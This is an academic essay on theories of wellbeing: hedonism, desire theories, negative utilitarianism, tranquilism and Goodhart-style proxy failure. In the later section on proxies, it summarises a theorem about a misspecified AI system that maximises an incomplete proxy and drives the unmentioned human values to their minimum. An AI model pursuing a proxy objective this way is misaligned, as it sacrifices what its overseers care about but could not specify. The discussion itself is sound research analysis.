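Tomasik tries to combine concern for feelings with concern for preferences. He pictures a decision as an election among the parts of a brain. If 55 per cent of the votes favour staying up to answer a comment and 45 per cent favour sleep, the preference for staying up is weak because it wins by only 10 points. The strength of a preference also depends on the number of voters. When someone's hand is in scalding water, many neurons send strong signals, nearly all of them for pulling it out. Tomasik thinks we should give some weight to the parts of the brain that lose the vote, especially those responsible for pleasure and suffering.

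This helps answer an objection to desire theories. A simple desire theory implies that torturing a pig is good for it if its strongest desire is to be tortured and that desire keeps growing while it is in agony. Tomasik describes an artificial mind in which something similar happens because the emotional centre's output is reversed on its way to the centre that controls behaviour. He calls this a "rigged election" and thinks concern for the emotional centre's votes should lead us to stop the suffering.

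But deciding which elections are rigged requires already having a view about which parts of the brain deserve a vote. In this case, the result looks wrong mainly because the creature is suffering, so the judgment seems to rest largely on hedonism. Tomasik also worries about overriding people's choices. Suppose a person's neurons would on balance accept a kick in the knee for a trip to an amusement park, but the person refuses. Tomasik's intuition is that nobody should force the kick on the person. He adds that outsiders may judge a person's interests less accurately than the person does, and that letting outsiders overrule people invites abuse.

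Tomasik says he may eventually side with idealised preferences, meaning what someone would want if she were wiser and knew more. Idealising preferences corrects some mistaken desires, but different ways of idealising a person could give different answers. Peter Singer moved the other way, from preferences to a form of hedonism on which only conscious experiences matter. Tomasik also suggests that the preference and hedonist views may be closer than they look, because part of what makes pain bad may be an implicit preference for it to stop.

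Pallies uses pleasure to explain why some desires matter. On his view, hedonic subjectivism, something is good for a person if she is disposed to take pleasure in it, and bad for her if she is disposed to take displeasure in it. Taking pleasure in something means having a pleasant experience that represents it. So if solar flares caused a man to feel pleasure without his being aware of them, he would not be taking pleasure in the flares.

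Pallies supports this with a case about two violinists playing at a party. Newbie expects the guests to ignore her and would be thrilled if they listened. Diva takes their attention for granted and would hate to be without it. Both prefer to have an attentive audience, and neither ever finds out whether she has one. Pallies thinks that attention would be very good for Newbie but do little for Diva, while being ignored would be very bad for Diva but do little harm to Newbie. The difference is explained by what each is disposed to enjoy or dislike, not by how strongly each prefers attention to being ignored.

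The view also implies that satisfying a desire isn't always a benefit. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood, 2019) distinguishes being disposed to try to get something from being genuinely attracted to it. Pallies imagines an addict who can release a drug into his blood by pressing a button on his wrist. The addict regularly feels an urge to press it, but he gets no pleasure from the drug or the thought of it, and he never feels anxious about running out. Pallies thinks the addict is no better off than someone who has neither the urge nor the drug.

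Hedonic subjectivism gives pleasure a different role than the signal view does. Lieder thinks feelings measure progress towards goals that matter independently of those feelings. Pallies thinks it is good for a mother that her son is alive because she would take pleasure in his being alive. If he were dead, a convincing lie that he was alive would give her the pleasure but not this further good. Pallies thinks pleasure is good too, and leaves open whether knowledge and achievement are good for people regardless of their attitudes.

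Pallies's view inherits some problems from desire theories. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger on a train and wanting him to recover from an illness. If the stranger recovers years later and the traveller never hears of it, it seems odd to say that the traveller's life has gone better. But hedonic subjectivism seems to imply that it has, because he would have been pleased to know. Pallies says he could exclude such cases, as desire theorists sometimes do, but is inclined not to.

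The view also leaves open how much the objects of pleasure count compared with pleasure itself, and choices like Yudkowsky's depend on this. Suppose his joy in research is worth 10 and the real discoveries add 8. Research is then worth 18 to him, which is more than a pill whose joy is worth 15 but less than one whose joy is worth 30. Stock said the pills would be far more enjoyable than research. Yudkowsky would be better off refusing them however enjoyable they were only if no amount of pleasure could outweigh the value of real discovery, and hedonic subjectivism provides no reason to think that.

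## The view that happiness cannot offset suffering

Other critics agree with hedonists that feelings matter in themselves but object to subtracting suffering from happiness. Some think that no pleasure can make up for any pain. Others think this only about extreme pain, or doubt that pleasure and pain have a common measure.

### What the subtraction requires

Suppose that Ann is suffering, and that Ben, Chloe and Diana are each half as happy as Ann is miserable. A utilitarian might write −2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = +1 and conclude that the four have more happiness than suffering in total. Knutsson (2016), who doubts that such sums describe anything real, explains that they require happiness and suffering to lie on a single scale that is the same for everyone. The scale also needs a true zero, so that "twice as much" means something, as it does for length or weight. The unit does not matter, since −4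 + 2 + 2 + 2 is also positive, and the figures can be rough.

Subtracting suffering from happiness requires comparing pains with pleasures, not just pains with pains and pleasures with pleasures. One headache might be twice as bad as another, and one holiday twice as enjoyable as another, even if there were no fact about how the holidays compare with the headaches. Knutsson gives a clearer example of things that don't share a scale. It hardly makes sense to say that a woman has close friendships to five times the extent that people deceive her.

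The exchange rate between happiness and suffering can decide whether a day was good or bad. If a man spends ten hours at +2 and one hour at −15, his total is

(10 × 2) − 15 = +5

If suffering counts one and a half times as much as happiness, his total is

(10 × 2) − (1.5 × 15) = −2.5

It turns negative at any rate above one and a third.

The neutral point matters most when a choice affects how many people there will be. If happiness is rated from 0 to 10, whether ten people at level 6 have a higher total than thirty people at level 5.5 depends on the neutral point, because each person adds only the amount by which their level exceeds it.

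| Neutral point | Ten people at level 6 | Thirty people at level 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 30 × 0.5 = 15 |
| 5.3 | 10 × 0.7 = 7 | 30 × 0.2 = 6 |

The larger group has the higher total if the neutral point is below 5.25, and the smaller group does if it is above 5.25. If the groups were the same size, moving the neutral point would change both totals equally and would not affect the ranking.

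Experts can disagree about whether a life scores above or below zero. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019) lists scores that the agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood and the animal welfare expert Sara Shields gave to the lives of American farm animals, on a scale from −10 to 10. They gave caged hens similar scores, −8 and −7, but Norwood gave chickens raised for meat 3 and Shields gave them −8. *The weight of suffering* (Mogensen, 2022) reports that American farms produced nearly 9 billion of these chickens in 2007. The total for their lives would be about +27 billion using Norwood's score and −72 billion using Shields's. More facts about chickens might not end the disagreement. Mogensen cites a study in which about 28 per cent of the birds had some pain from leg problems just before slaughter. Two people could accept that figure and still disagree about whether plentiful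 food and litter to scratch in make up for the pain.

### Whether such a scale exists

The utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö has refined Edgeworth's method of counting just-noticeable steps in pleasure. Suppose a patient can't tell state A from state B, or B from C, but can tell that C is worse than A. Tännsjö infers that B lies between A and C, so differences too small to notice directly also count.

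Knutsson objects that Adam may notice twice as many steps of displeasure as Bob without suffering twice as much, because he may only be better at telling his experiences apart. Tännsjö accepts that beings with a finer sensibility count for more, and thinks that anyone who objects to this is really objecting to hedonistic utilitarianism. But someone could believe that only pleasure and pain matter and still doubt that the number of steps measures them. Counting steps also compares pleasure with pain only if one step above zero is as large as one step below it, and nobody can check this by noticing differences between experiences.

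A brain scanner could not by itself establish that Ann's suffering is twice as great as Ben's happiness. Someone would first have to decide how to weigh processes in Ann's brain against processes in Ben's. Researchers could then use brain scans to apply that decision consistently, but the scans couldn't show that it was right.

Knutsson concludes that when people say a population contains more happiness than suffering, they are partly expressing a value judgement. He finds a similar idea in Derek Parfit, who held that a pleasure is greater than a pain if we have reason to choose both over neither. For example, it might be worth enduring intense cold on a summit for the sake of a sublime view. On this account, we can't first measure the pain and the pleasure and then ask whether the climb was worth it, because judging the pleasure to be greater already involves judging that it is worth the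 pain.

Tomasik accepts this and openly makes up his numbers. When he says one creature's suffering is a hundred times as great as another's happiness, he means he cares about it a hundred times as much. The resulting total can still surprise him, and he then has to change either the numbers or his overall judgement. This is more honest than pretending to have measured something, but a hedonic utilitarian who adopts this approach can no longer say the total is a fact that people discover.

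Most economists share Knutsson's doubts about comparing people, though some, such as Yew-Kwang Ng, think the measurement is possible in principle. Knutsson doesn't claim to have proved it impossible. Nearly everyone would agree that a week of torture contains more suffering than a biscuit contains pleasure, and a theory of value can use comparisons this lopsided. The doubts are most serious for close calls and for sums over very different creatures, such as the totals for chickens.

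### Popper and negative utilitarianism

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper wrote that "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure", and especially not one person's pain by another's pleasure. The passage, which Ord quotes in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, contains two arguments. Popper thought that suffering makes a direct appeal for help, while there is no similar call to make someone happier who is already doing well. He also accused utilitarians of assuming a continuous scale on which pain is a negative amount of pleasure.

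Popper proposed a principle for public policy, alongside tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny. According to Ord, Popper later said he never meant it as a test of right and wrong. A classical utilitarian can agree with much of it as policy, because relieving misery is often easier than making contented people happier, and often does more good, even if happiness and suffering count equally. Popper's observation that suffering is urgent therefore doesn't show that happiness counts for less.

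In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart named the view that we should minimise suffering "negative utilitarianism". Ord distinguishes four versions, which differ in how much weight they give to happiness.

| Version | How happiness counts | Is a pinprick worth a year of joy? | Is torture worth any amount of joy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Not at all | No | No |
| Lexical | Only to break ties | No | No |
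| Lexical threshold | Fully or partly, up to some level of suffering | Yes | No |
| Weak | Less than suffering | Yes, if the joy is great enough | Yes, if there is enough joy |

Ord argues against the absolute version by imagining a world full of love and excitement, without any suffering, whose people are at risk of being reduced to lives with only the mild pleasures of piped music and potatoes. An absolute negative utilitarian who could prevent this would have no reason to do so. The lexical version avoids that result, but suppose that one of these people pricks her thumb on a rose, and the scent more than makes up for the pain. If the only way to spare her that pain were to reduce everyone to music and potatoes, a lexical negative utilitarian would have to do it, even though everyone would be worse off, including her. These examples are good reasons to reject both versions, unless one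 already believes that nobody in the duller world would be missing anything.

Ord thinks the weak version, though it looks more moderate, may not make sense. To say that suffering counts one and a half times as much as happiness, we need a way to measure both before deciding how much they count. Benthamite, who makes online videos about ethics, suggests defining a unit of happiness as the amount felt by the happiest brain that could be built from a fixed number of particles, and a unit of suffering as the amount felt by the brain that suffers most, built from the same number. This gives the claim a meaning, but it gives no reason to think that the two brains feel equally strongly, so someone who counts the suffering double might only be correcting for a bad choice of units.

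The same problem arises in the example of the man with one terrible hour. A weak negative utilitarian might put the hour at −15 and multiply it by 1.5. A classical utilitarian might put it at −22.5. They would agree about every choice involving such an hour, and if Parfit is right about what "greater" means, it is hard to see what they would still disagree about.

A weak negative utilitarian could instead measure happiness and suffering by how much they add to or take from a person's wellbeing. Ord thinks this leads to a worse problem. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering for 10 units of happiness, and everyone's life would go better as a result. If suffering counts morally more than twice as much as happiness, we are obliged to prevent the exchange and leave everyone worse off, which is hard to reconcile with concern for people.

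### The painless end of all life

Smart also pointed out that if only suffering counts, a ruler who could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly ought to do so, because this would prevent all future suffering. Many philosophers treat this as a decisive objection to negative utilitarianism.

In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson replies that classical utilitarians face similar cases. If someone could painlessly kill everyone and replace them with slightly happier beings, and nothing else would do more good, a classical utilitarian would have to approve, even if the people killed were living in a paradise. If the replacements were far more numerous, with more happiness and also more suffering, a classical utilitarian might have to approve of the killing, while a negative utilitarian would have to oppose it.

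A classical utilitarian could say that his theory recommends killing everyone in fewer situations than negative utilitarianism does. Knutsson answers that there is no clear way to count possible situations. Still, classical utilitarianism recommends the killing only if it would replace our future with a better one or prevent a future that would be bad on balance, whereas negative utilitarianism requires only the prospect of some suffering. But if the killing itself shocks us, it should shock us in both cases.

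Even some critics concede much of this. The Center for Reducing Suffering quotes the philosopher Johan Gustafsson as saying that objections that apply equally to classical and negative utilitarianism have little force when we compare the two. Such objections could still be reasons to reject both theories. For example, someone may reject both because they think it is wrong to kill people to achieve a better total. They may still accept the negative utilitarian's view of which outcomes are best, while denying that it justifies killing anyone.

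### Suffering that no happiness can outweigh

Threshold views are easier to sympathise with. David Pearce, whom Ord quotes, says that no amount of happiness enjoyed by some can justify the horrors of Auschwitz. Someone can believe this and still think that happiness can outweigh minor pain.

A common objection relies on the idea that suffering can change in small steps. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2021), in *Against Negative Utilitarianism*, starts with a headache as bad as torture, at 100,000 units of pain. Five headaches at 99,999 units seem worse than that one, and 25 at 99,998 seem worse than the five. If each further step multiplies the number of headaches by five and reduces the pain of each by one unit, we eventually reach 5⁹⁹⁹⁰⁰ mild headaches of 100 units, which together would be worse than the torture. If some amount of happiness can make up for each mild headache, then enough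 happiness should be able to make up for them all, and so for the torture.

Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject a step in the argument. If the threshold is at 10,000 units, then one person's pain at 10,001 is worse than any number of people's pain at 9,999, though nobody could feel the difference. Saying that the threshold is vague doesn't obviously help, since each step still either makes things worse or doesn't. It is also hard to accept that enough headaches are worse than torture. But nobody can picture a number with 70,000 digits, so intuitions about that many headaches deserve little trust either way.

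Knutsson has suggested another reply, which Bentham's Bulldog quotes. The value of happiness might approach a ceiling, say a million units, so that suffering that counts for two million could never be outweighed. This removes the sharp line between pains. But if mild headaches count for 100 units each and their total has no ceiling, 10,001 of them would also outweigh all possible happiness, so torture would no longer be special in this respect.

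Mogensen shows that a threshold view follows from two claims that many people find plausible:

- Some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
- However many excellent lives we add to a population, we make things worse if we also add enough lives that are not worth living.

He also assumes that any two populations are comparable, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which option is better. If one tortured life were no worse than some number *k* of barely bad lives, then two tortured lives would be no worse than 2*k* barely bad ones, and ten billion no worse than ten billion times *k*. That contradicts the claim about torture, so a single tortured life must be worse than any number of barely bad ones. But however many excellent lives there are, some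 number of barely bad lives outweighs them. One tortured life is worse than that number of barely bad lives, so it also outweighs the excellent lives.

A classical utilitarian rejects the claim about torture. If a tortured life is worth −1,000 and a barely bad one −1, ten billion tortured lives total −10 trillion, while eleven trillion barely bad lives total −11 trillion, which is worse. Philosophers call this the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, and most people dislike it. The argument from small steps is a reason to accept it, because it casts doubt on the idea that some number of terrible things could be worse than any number of mild ones.

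Another option is to reject the claim about excellent lives. Perhaps some lives are so rich in meaning or autonomy that they justify any number of lives that fall just short of being worth living. Mogensen thinks that whether the world is good on balance could depend on whether this is true. There are around 10,000 trillion ants, and most wild animals may die soon after birth. If their lives are slightly bad, and enough slightly bad lives can outweigh any amount of good, the world may well be bad on balance. A hedonic utilitarian can't easily reject the claim, because doing so requires a kind of value that no amount of ordinary pleasure could equal.

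Giving up the assumption that any two populations are comparable helps less. It still follows that some number of tortured lives outweighs any number of good ones, and if that number is ten billion, it is tiny compared with one estimate of 10²⁸ future people. A defender could set the threshold at suffering so extreme that perhaps nobody will ever experience it. This avoids the conclusion that extinction would be better, but the threshold would no longer reflect the thought about Auschwitz.

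Some people find support for a threshold in Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one neglected child. A few citizens learn this and walk away. Mogensen thinks readers sympathise with them because using a child in this way is wrong, not because her suffering outweighs the city's happiness. Walking away doesn't help her, after all. When he instead imagines that the child lives in a distant country and that rescuing her would happen to destroy the city's happiness, he no longer feels that the citizens must give it up. Others still do, so the story doesn't settle the matter, but it shows that people can easily mistake a judgement about wrongdoing for one about value.

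Extreme suffering is also hard to offset on other theories of wellbeing. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, describes Tim, who is in extraordinary pain but has friends, love and knowledge. It would seem foolish for him to choose an extra day of torture to have these goods for a day longer. One reader of the article suggested that opinions might change if Tim had frostbite on a polar expedition that he and his oldest friends had spent years training for. Perhaps they would, but few people would change their minds if the pain were as bad as torture and had no end in sight.

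### Happiness as the absence of craving

Gloor (2017), in *Tranquilism*, denies that pleasure has any positive value, so the view needs no exchange rate between happiness and suffering. On this view, an experience is as good as it can be when the person having it feels no craving to change it. A craving is a conscious need for the present experience to be different, such as a smoker's longing for a cigarette or a walker's wish to take off a tight shoe. Stronger cravings are worse. Pleasure matters because it removes cravings, but calm contentment does this just as well as ecstasy.

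The idea comes from Buddhism and Epicurus. Gloor illustrates it with someone lying half asleep in a warm bed, perfectly comfortable. She learns that if she walks through the cold for a minute, she can have two hours of the most intense pleasure of her life, though she will remember nothing afterwards. She might go because she has decided to collect pleasures, or because imagining the pleasure makes her crave it. But if she feels no craving, Gloor sees nothing wrong with her staying in bed.

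Most people can probably see the appeal of staying in bed. A hedonist can explain this by saying that a person in bed doesn't miss the pleasure she forgoes, and that people often fail to miss things that would have been good for them. Gloor replies that this judges her experience from outside. He argues that a man absorbed in eating potatoes has no complaint, and that pizza would be better only to someone comparing the two meals. But people also judge from outside when they say that a contented man is no worse off than an ecstatic one. His lack of complaint shows that nothing bothers him, but he could still lack something good.

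Happiness can also be described as the mirror image of craving, a wish for the present experience to continue. Gloor answers that some happiness involves no such wish. For example, people who feel content after taking a sleeping pill rarely fight to stay awake and enjoy the feeling. He accepts, though, that even a complete description of how happiness motivates people would leave open whether it is good in itself. The same is true of his own account. If wanting and liking are separate processes in the brain, as Berridge found, then a theory that counts only cravings needs an argument for leaving out liking.

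Under tranquilism, a life can score at most zero, and every craving lowers the score. The man with ten pleasant hours and one terrible one gets no credit for the pleasant hours. As far as experience goes, dreamless sleep is as good as bliss, and an empty world is better than one with many happy people and a few who suffer. Gloor limits the claim to experience because he thinks other things may matter, including people's goals. A woman who wants to go on living can therefore have a strong claim to do so, even though her death would create no cravings. He thinks tranquilism is most plausible when applied to whether to create new people, who have no goals yet.

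### Trading pain for pleasure within a life and between lives

Classical utilitarians reply to all these views that people accept pain for the sake of pleasure every day. Ord gives the examples of going to the gym and sprinting for a bus to reach the theatre on time. If pain and pleasure had no common measure, such choices would be arbitrary, and if pleasure had no positive value, many of them would be mistakes.

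This is fairly good evidence against the absolute and lexical versions, but Tomasik points out, in a reply to Bentham's Bulldog, that someone who gives up a pleasure may suffer from missing it. A woman who sprints for the bus may be avoiding an evening of disappointment. A better test would involve a pleasure that nobody expects or craves. Bentham's Bulldog imagines that people unexpectedly feel unfathomable bliss just before they die, in exchange for a pinprick. Tomasik agrees that the bliss seems worth the pinprick, probably even if someone else gets pricked. He gives suffering far more weight than most people do, so his agreement is some evidence against these versions.

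Choices are a less reliable guide when the pain is extreme. Tomasik would refuse a minute of torture even for a googol (10¹⁰⁰) years of bliss. But he suspects that he might answer differently after experiencing some of the bliss, and that many people who had accepted would change their minds after a few seconds of torture. These answers imply different exchange rates between happiness and suffering, and it isn't clear which should count.

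The defence is even weaker when one person has the pain and another has the pleasure. The woman who runs for the bus chose to run and gets to see the play. If she had to run so that a stranger could see it, nothing would make up for her discomfort. In *Negative Utilitarianism and Justice*, Contestabile (2005) distinguishes compensation within one person's life from compensation between people, and connects Popper's remark about one man's pain and another man's pleasure with this familiar worry about utilitarianism.

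The economist John Harsanyi asked what people would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone. Suppose a policy gives nine people +2 each and one person −15. The total is +3, so someone with an equal chance of being any of the ten can expect +0.3, and Harsanyi thought it rational to accept. The philosopher John Rawls thought that people in this position would refuse, to protect themselves against the worst outcome. Contestabile explains that their disagreement is largely about how much risk it is rational to take. Even if Harsanyi is right about that, the person at −15 never took a gamble, and telling him that he might have been one of the other nine doesn't compensate him for his suffering.

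A hedonist can also question how much the boundary between people matters. Bentham's Bulldog thinks of ethics as what an egoist would choose if he were going to live through everybody's experiences. Rawlette's claim that a person is only a loosely connected set of experiences also makes the boundary seem less important. But Tomasik uses a similar idea to reach the opposite conclusion. If each moment of experience belongs, in effect, to a different person, then someone who accepts agony now for bliss later is harming one person to benefit another, and trade-offs within a life become as doubtful as trade-offs between lives. Doubts about personal identity make the two kinds of trade-off more alike, but they don't show whether we should accept both or doubt both.

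People's choices in their own lives therefore support the claim that pleasure can outweigh mild pain. They don't support a right to impose pain on one person for another's pleasure, which hedonic utilitarians also need. Hedonic utilitarians could say that we are reluctant to impose such pain because we think the act is wrong, not because we think the outcome is bad, as Mogensen says about Omelas. But on their theory the right act is whichever has the best outcome, so they must explain why we shouldn't trust that reluctance.

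### Getting the exchange rate wrong

A hedonist who uses the wrong exchange rate between happiness and suffering still values the right things, but in the wrong proportions. The rate matters only when more happiness comes with more suffering. If a doctor can cure a migraine without reducing anyone's happiness, the cure is an improvement whether suffering counts as much as happiness or a hundred times as much.

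In those cases the mistake can be very serious. Tomasik grants that, by a typical classical utilitarian's count, the future might contain several times as much happiness as suffering, perhaps even ten times as much. If it contains ten times as much, someone who gives suffering five times as much weight as happiness should hope for a larger future, and someone who gives it twenty times as much weight should hope for a smaller one. Whichever of them is wrong would be working to make the world worse. Tomasik notes that a weak negative utilitarian who gives suffering enough extra weight will usually act like someone who thinks torture can never be outweighed.

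A mistake about what is valuable differs from a mistake about how to weigh happiness against suffering, because it can mean that a gain in happiness is worthless even when it involves no added suffering. If a drug ended the distress of a mother whose son is missing at sea without dulling any of her pleasures, it would count as an improvement however much weight suffering was given relative to happiness. But if what is good for her is having her son home, the drug may leave her worse off by making her stop looking for him.

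## When maximising a proxy makes things worse

Critics who see happiness as a proxy fear that if we maximised it, we would lose the other things that make life good. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a theorem about this kind of loss. They had in mind machines with badly described goals, but the theorem applies to anyone who maximises some of what matters and leaves out the rest.

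### Why the omitted goods run out

In their model, a person cares about L features of the world, and her true utility rises whenever any of them increases. She uses a powerful machine to improve the world, but she can describe only some of these features to it, so it maximises a proxy utility that rises with each feature she described and does not depend on the others. Because resources are limited, only states s with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where the cost function C rises with every feature. Each feature also has a floor below which it cannot fall.

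According to the theorem, if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted feature will be at its minimum. While any omitted feature is above its minimum, the machine can lower it slightly, which frees some resources without changing the proxy. It can then use those resources to increase a feature that the proxy includes, which raises the proxy. So the machine has not yet maximised the proxy and will not stop there. This is true however much the person cares about the omitted feature, because that feature doesn't enter the machine's calculation.

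Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the wellbeing of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The highest possible total is 20, with 5 of each. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and community wellbeing is the hardest. Suppose the designers tell the system to maximise only the sum of revenue and engagement. If none of the four can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 of each of those two and none of the others, for a total of about 14.1. In the paper's own run of the example, true utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell.

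They add that reducing the omitted features to their lowest possible values "may not even be suboptimal". Whether it is bad depends on how much those features matter and how low those values are.

### A world of happiness and beauty

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with only two features, happiness x and beauty y. The value of a state is x + y. Neither feature can fall below zero, and the limit on resources is

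2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Each further unit of happiness or beauty therefore takes twice as many resources as the one before. The best state divides resources equally, so that 2^x and 2^y are both 10. Happiness and beauty are then about 3.32 each, and the total value is about 6.64.

Suppose beauty is hard to measure, so a planner maximises happiness alone. By the theorem, beauty falls to zero. That leaves 2^x = 19, so happiness reaches about 4.25, which is also the total value. The theorem doesn't say what route the planner takes, but a natural one from a start at (3, 3) looks like this:

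| Stage | Happiness | Beauty | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Planner has used the spare resources | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Planner has cut beauty to 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Planner has cut beauty to 1 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Planner has cut beauty to 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first the planner makes things better, because there are resources to spare and nobody has to give anything up. After that, the planner trades beauty for happiness, and each unit of beauty given up adds less happiness than the one before, with the last adding only 0.08.

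If the planner instead starts at (2, 2), where the value is 4, ending at 4.25 is a small gain, even though all the beauty has gone. He could have done far better by pursuing both goods, but people in that world are still better off than if he had done nothing.

### When the loss is certain

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for a condition that would guarantee a loss, and found one that Neth calls Compactness. Roughly, it requires that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or bad. Precisely, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach at least that level must form a closed and bounded set. When this holds, maximising an incomplete proxy can push true utility below any given level, provided that some omitted feature can fall low enough. If beauty in Neth's example could fall to −10, the planner would end with happiness of about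 4.32 and a total of about −5.7.

Neth thinks this condition is too weak in one respect and too strong in another. It is too weak because it shows only what would happen if the floors were low enough, and they may not be. His example satisfies Compactness, but the planner who starts at (2, 2) improves things, because beauty can't fall below zero.

It is too strong because no utility function with a lower limit can satisfy it. Suppose we convert every value in the example to a number between 0 and 1, keeping the states in the same order from worst to best. Compactness now fails, although the planner makes exactly the same mistake as before. Neth concludes that the condition misses what goes wrong when people maximise proxies, and he proposes two others:

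- **Minimal Balance:** in every state with the highest possible true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its floor.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted feature is above its floor now, and every possible state in which it is at its floor is worse than the present one.

If Minimal Balance holds, a planner who maximises the proxy won't reach the best state. If Actual Balance holds, the planner will end up in a worse state than the one they started in. The happiness and beauty example satisfies Minimal Balance wherever the planner starts. It satisfies Actual Balance if the planner starts at (3, 3), but not at (2, 2).

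These conditions also require less measurement. To apply Actual Balance, we only need to be able to rank the relevant states as better or worse, so a critic of hedonism can use it without saying how many units of happiness a friendship is worth. This partly answers a referee in NeurIPS's published reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), who doubted that a single number could capture human preferences over broad and general matters.

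But Actual Balance assumes most of what the critic wants to prove. The theorem shows that maximising happiness would drive the omitted goods to their floors. Actual Balance is the assumption that this would be worse than the present, and the mathematics gives no reason to believe it. Another NeurIPS referee similarly complained that the original paper's assumption that utility and cost rise with every feature was "doing a lot of work".

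Neth accepts Actual Balance on the grounds that the world is already somewhat well-rounded, so we should be wary of sacrificing what we can't measure. This is plausible for people who have friends, interesting work and some freedom, but much less plausible for a caged hen, who has little of value to lose.

Minimal Balance can also fail when the omitted good has value. In another of Neth's examples, two features take the same resources per unit, and there can be at most 5 units in total, but one feature is worth twice as much as the other. If happiness is the more valuable one, the best state has 5 units of happiness and no beauty, for a value of 10. Moving one unit of resources from happiness to beauty would lower the value to 9. So someone who thinks several things are good could still have reason to maximise happiness, if it is valuable enough for the resources it takes.

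Where the planner does lose value by maximising happiness, it may be worth giving up some value to find out what he is leaving out. Neth defines ideal proxy loss as the gap in value between the best possible state and the one the proxy leads to, which is about 2.4 in the first example. The planner should therefore measure beauty properly if doing so would use up 1 unit of value, but if it would use up 3, he would do better to maximise happiness and accept the loss.

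### Rat tails and typing at lunch

In 1902, French officials in Hanoi feared bubonic plague and paid a reward for every dead rat. When the corpses became a nuisance, the officials paid for tails instead. People soon noticed rats without tails in the city, perhaps left alive to breed. Some residents farmed rats for the reward. When the officials ended the scheme, these residents set their rats free and the rat population surged.

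John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that the same thing happens in firms, brains and ecosystems. In their terms, a regulator (the officials) has a goal (fewer rats) and rewards or selects agents (the residents) by a proxy (tails). They think this creates pressure towards proxy failure when what the agents gain or lose depends on the proxy, and some ways of producing it serve the goal less well than others.

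Maximising a proxy can make things worse when people deliberately cheat. When Lincoln Electric paid its typists by the keystroke, some apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key. But proxies can also fail when nobody intends to cheat. An observer in 1920 saw 18 newborn opossums reach their mother's pouch and compete for 13 teats. John and colleagues interpret the race as a test of the infants' quality. Marsupial infants have unusually strong forearms, and a weak infant that puts its growth into its forearms can beat a healthier one that grows evenly.

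Unlike the theorem, this account does not imply that omitted goods always reach their floors. John and colleagues say that failure is often only partial because something limits it. A firm that rewards useless work may go bankrupt, and animals that fall for misleading signals leave fewer descendants. They also think that regulators can rarely do without proxies, because many goals are hard to observe and nobody can foresee every result of an action.

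The psychologist José-Miguel Fernández-Dols objects to classing proxies as successes or failures at all. In *On abstract goals' perverse effects on proxies* (2024), he says that most proxies are attempts to translate an abstract goal with many meanings into one concrete measure, which is impossible. This seems wrong about Hanoi, where the goal was clear and the scheme plainly failed. The objection is stronger when the goal is wellbeing, because a critic who calls happiness a failed proxy for wellbeing has to explain what wellbeing is.

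When John and colleagues apply their account to the brain, they describe dopamine as a proxy for value and treat addiction as a case of proxy failure. They say their account works whether the goal is the organism's fitness, utility or wellbeing. A hedonist can accept this and say that the goal is happiness. An addict who craves a drug he no longer enjoys is then pursuing a proxy for happiness, and his case is a warning against confusing the proxy with happiness itself.

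In *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, the psychiatrist George Ainslie (2024) says that fitness is the wrong goal to attribute to people. He thinks that people perceive their welfare as a pattern of reward, and that its connection with evolutionary success is "purely historic". He would call an addictive reward a hijacker only if people's preference for it is temporary. If the preference were stable, the reward would differ from a normal goal only in that it might eventually reduce fitness. This helps the hedonist against anyone who says that pleasure fails as a proxy for wellbeing whenever it stops serving survival. It doesn't show that welfare consists in reward, since people could be mistaken about what their welfare consists in.

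### Why the theorem cannot refute hedonism

The theorem proves a loss only if something besides happiness has value, which hedonists deny. The next table shows the result for the planner who starts at (3, 3) and maximises happiness, evaluated under three views of what is good. Beauty can stand for friendship, knowledge or anything else that a critic thinks hedonists leave out.

| What has value | Value at the start | Value after maximising happiness | Best possible value |
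|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness only | 3 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Happiness and beauty | 6 | 4.25 | 6.64 |
| Beauty only | 3 | 0 | 4.25 |

The planner has done as well as possible if only happiness has value, but he has lost everything if happiness matters only as a sign of something else. The mathematics is the same in every row, so we can't use it to decide which row is right.

A hedonist could make the same argument in reverse. Someone who aims at both happiness and beauty ends up with about 3.32 units of happiness when she could have had 4.25. By the hedonist's standard, she has maximised a bad proxy and wasted resources on beauty. Citing Goodhart's law against hedonism therefore begs the question unless the critic has a separate argument, such as one based on people's refusal of a pill that simulates the joy of discovery. If that argument is correct, the theorem describes how much could go wrong.

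The theorem affects hedonists in practice because they have to rely on incomplete measures of happiness, such as survey answers. Neth concludes that anyone who acts by maximising a fixed measure will often defeat their own purpose in the long run, and he applies this to cost-benefit analysis and effective altruism. A hedonist can accept this warning, use several measures and avoid optimising any of them too far, while still believing that happiness is the only thing good in itself.

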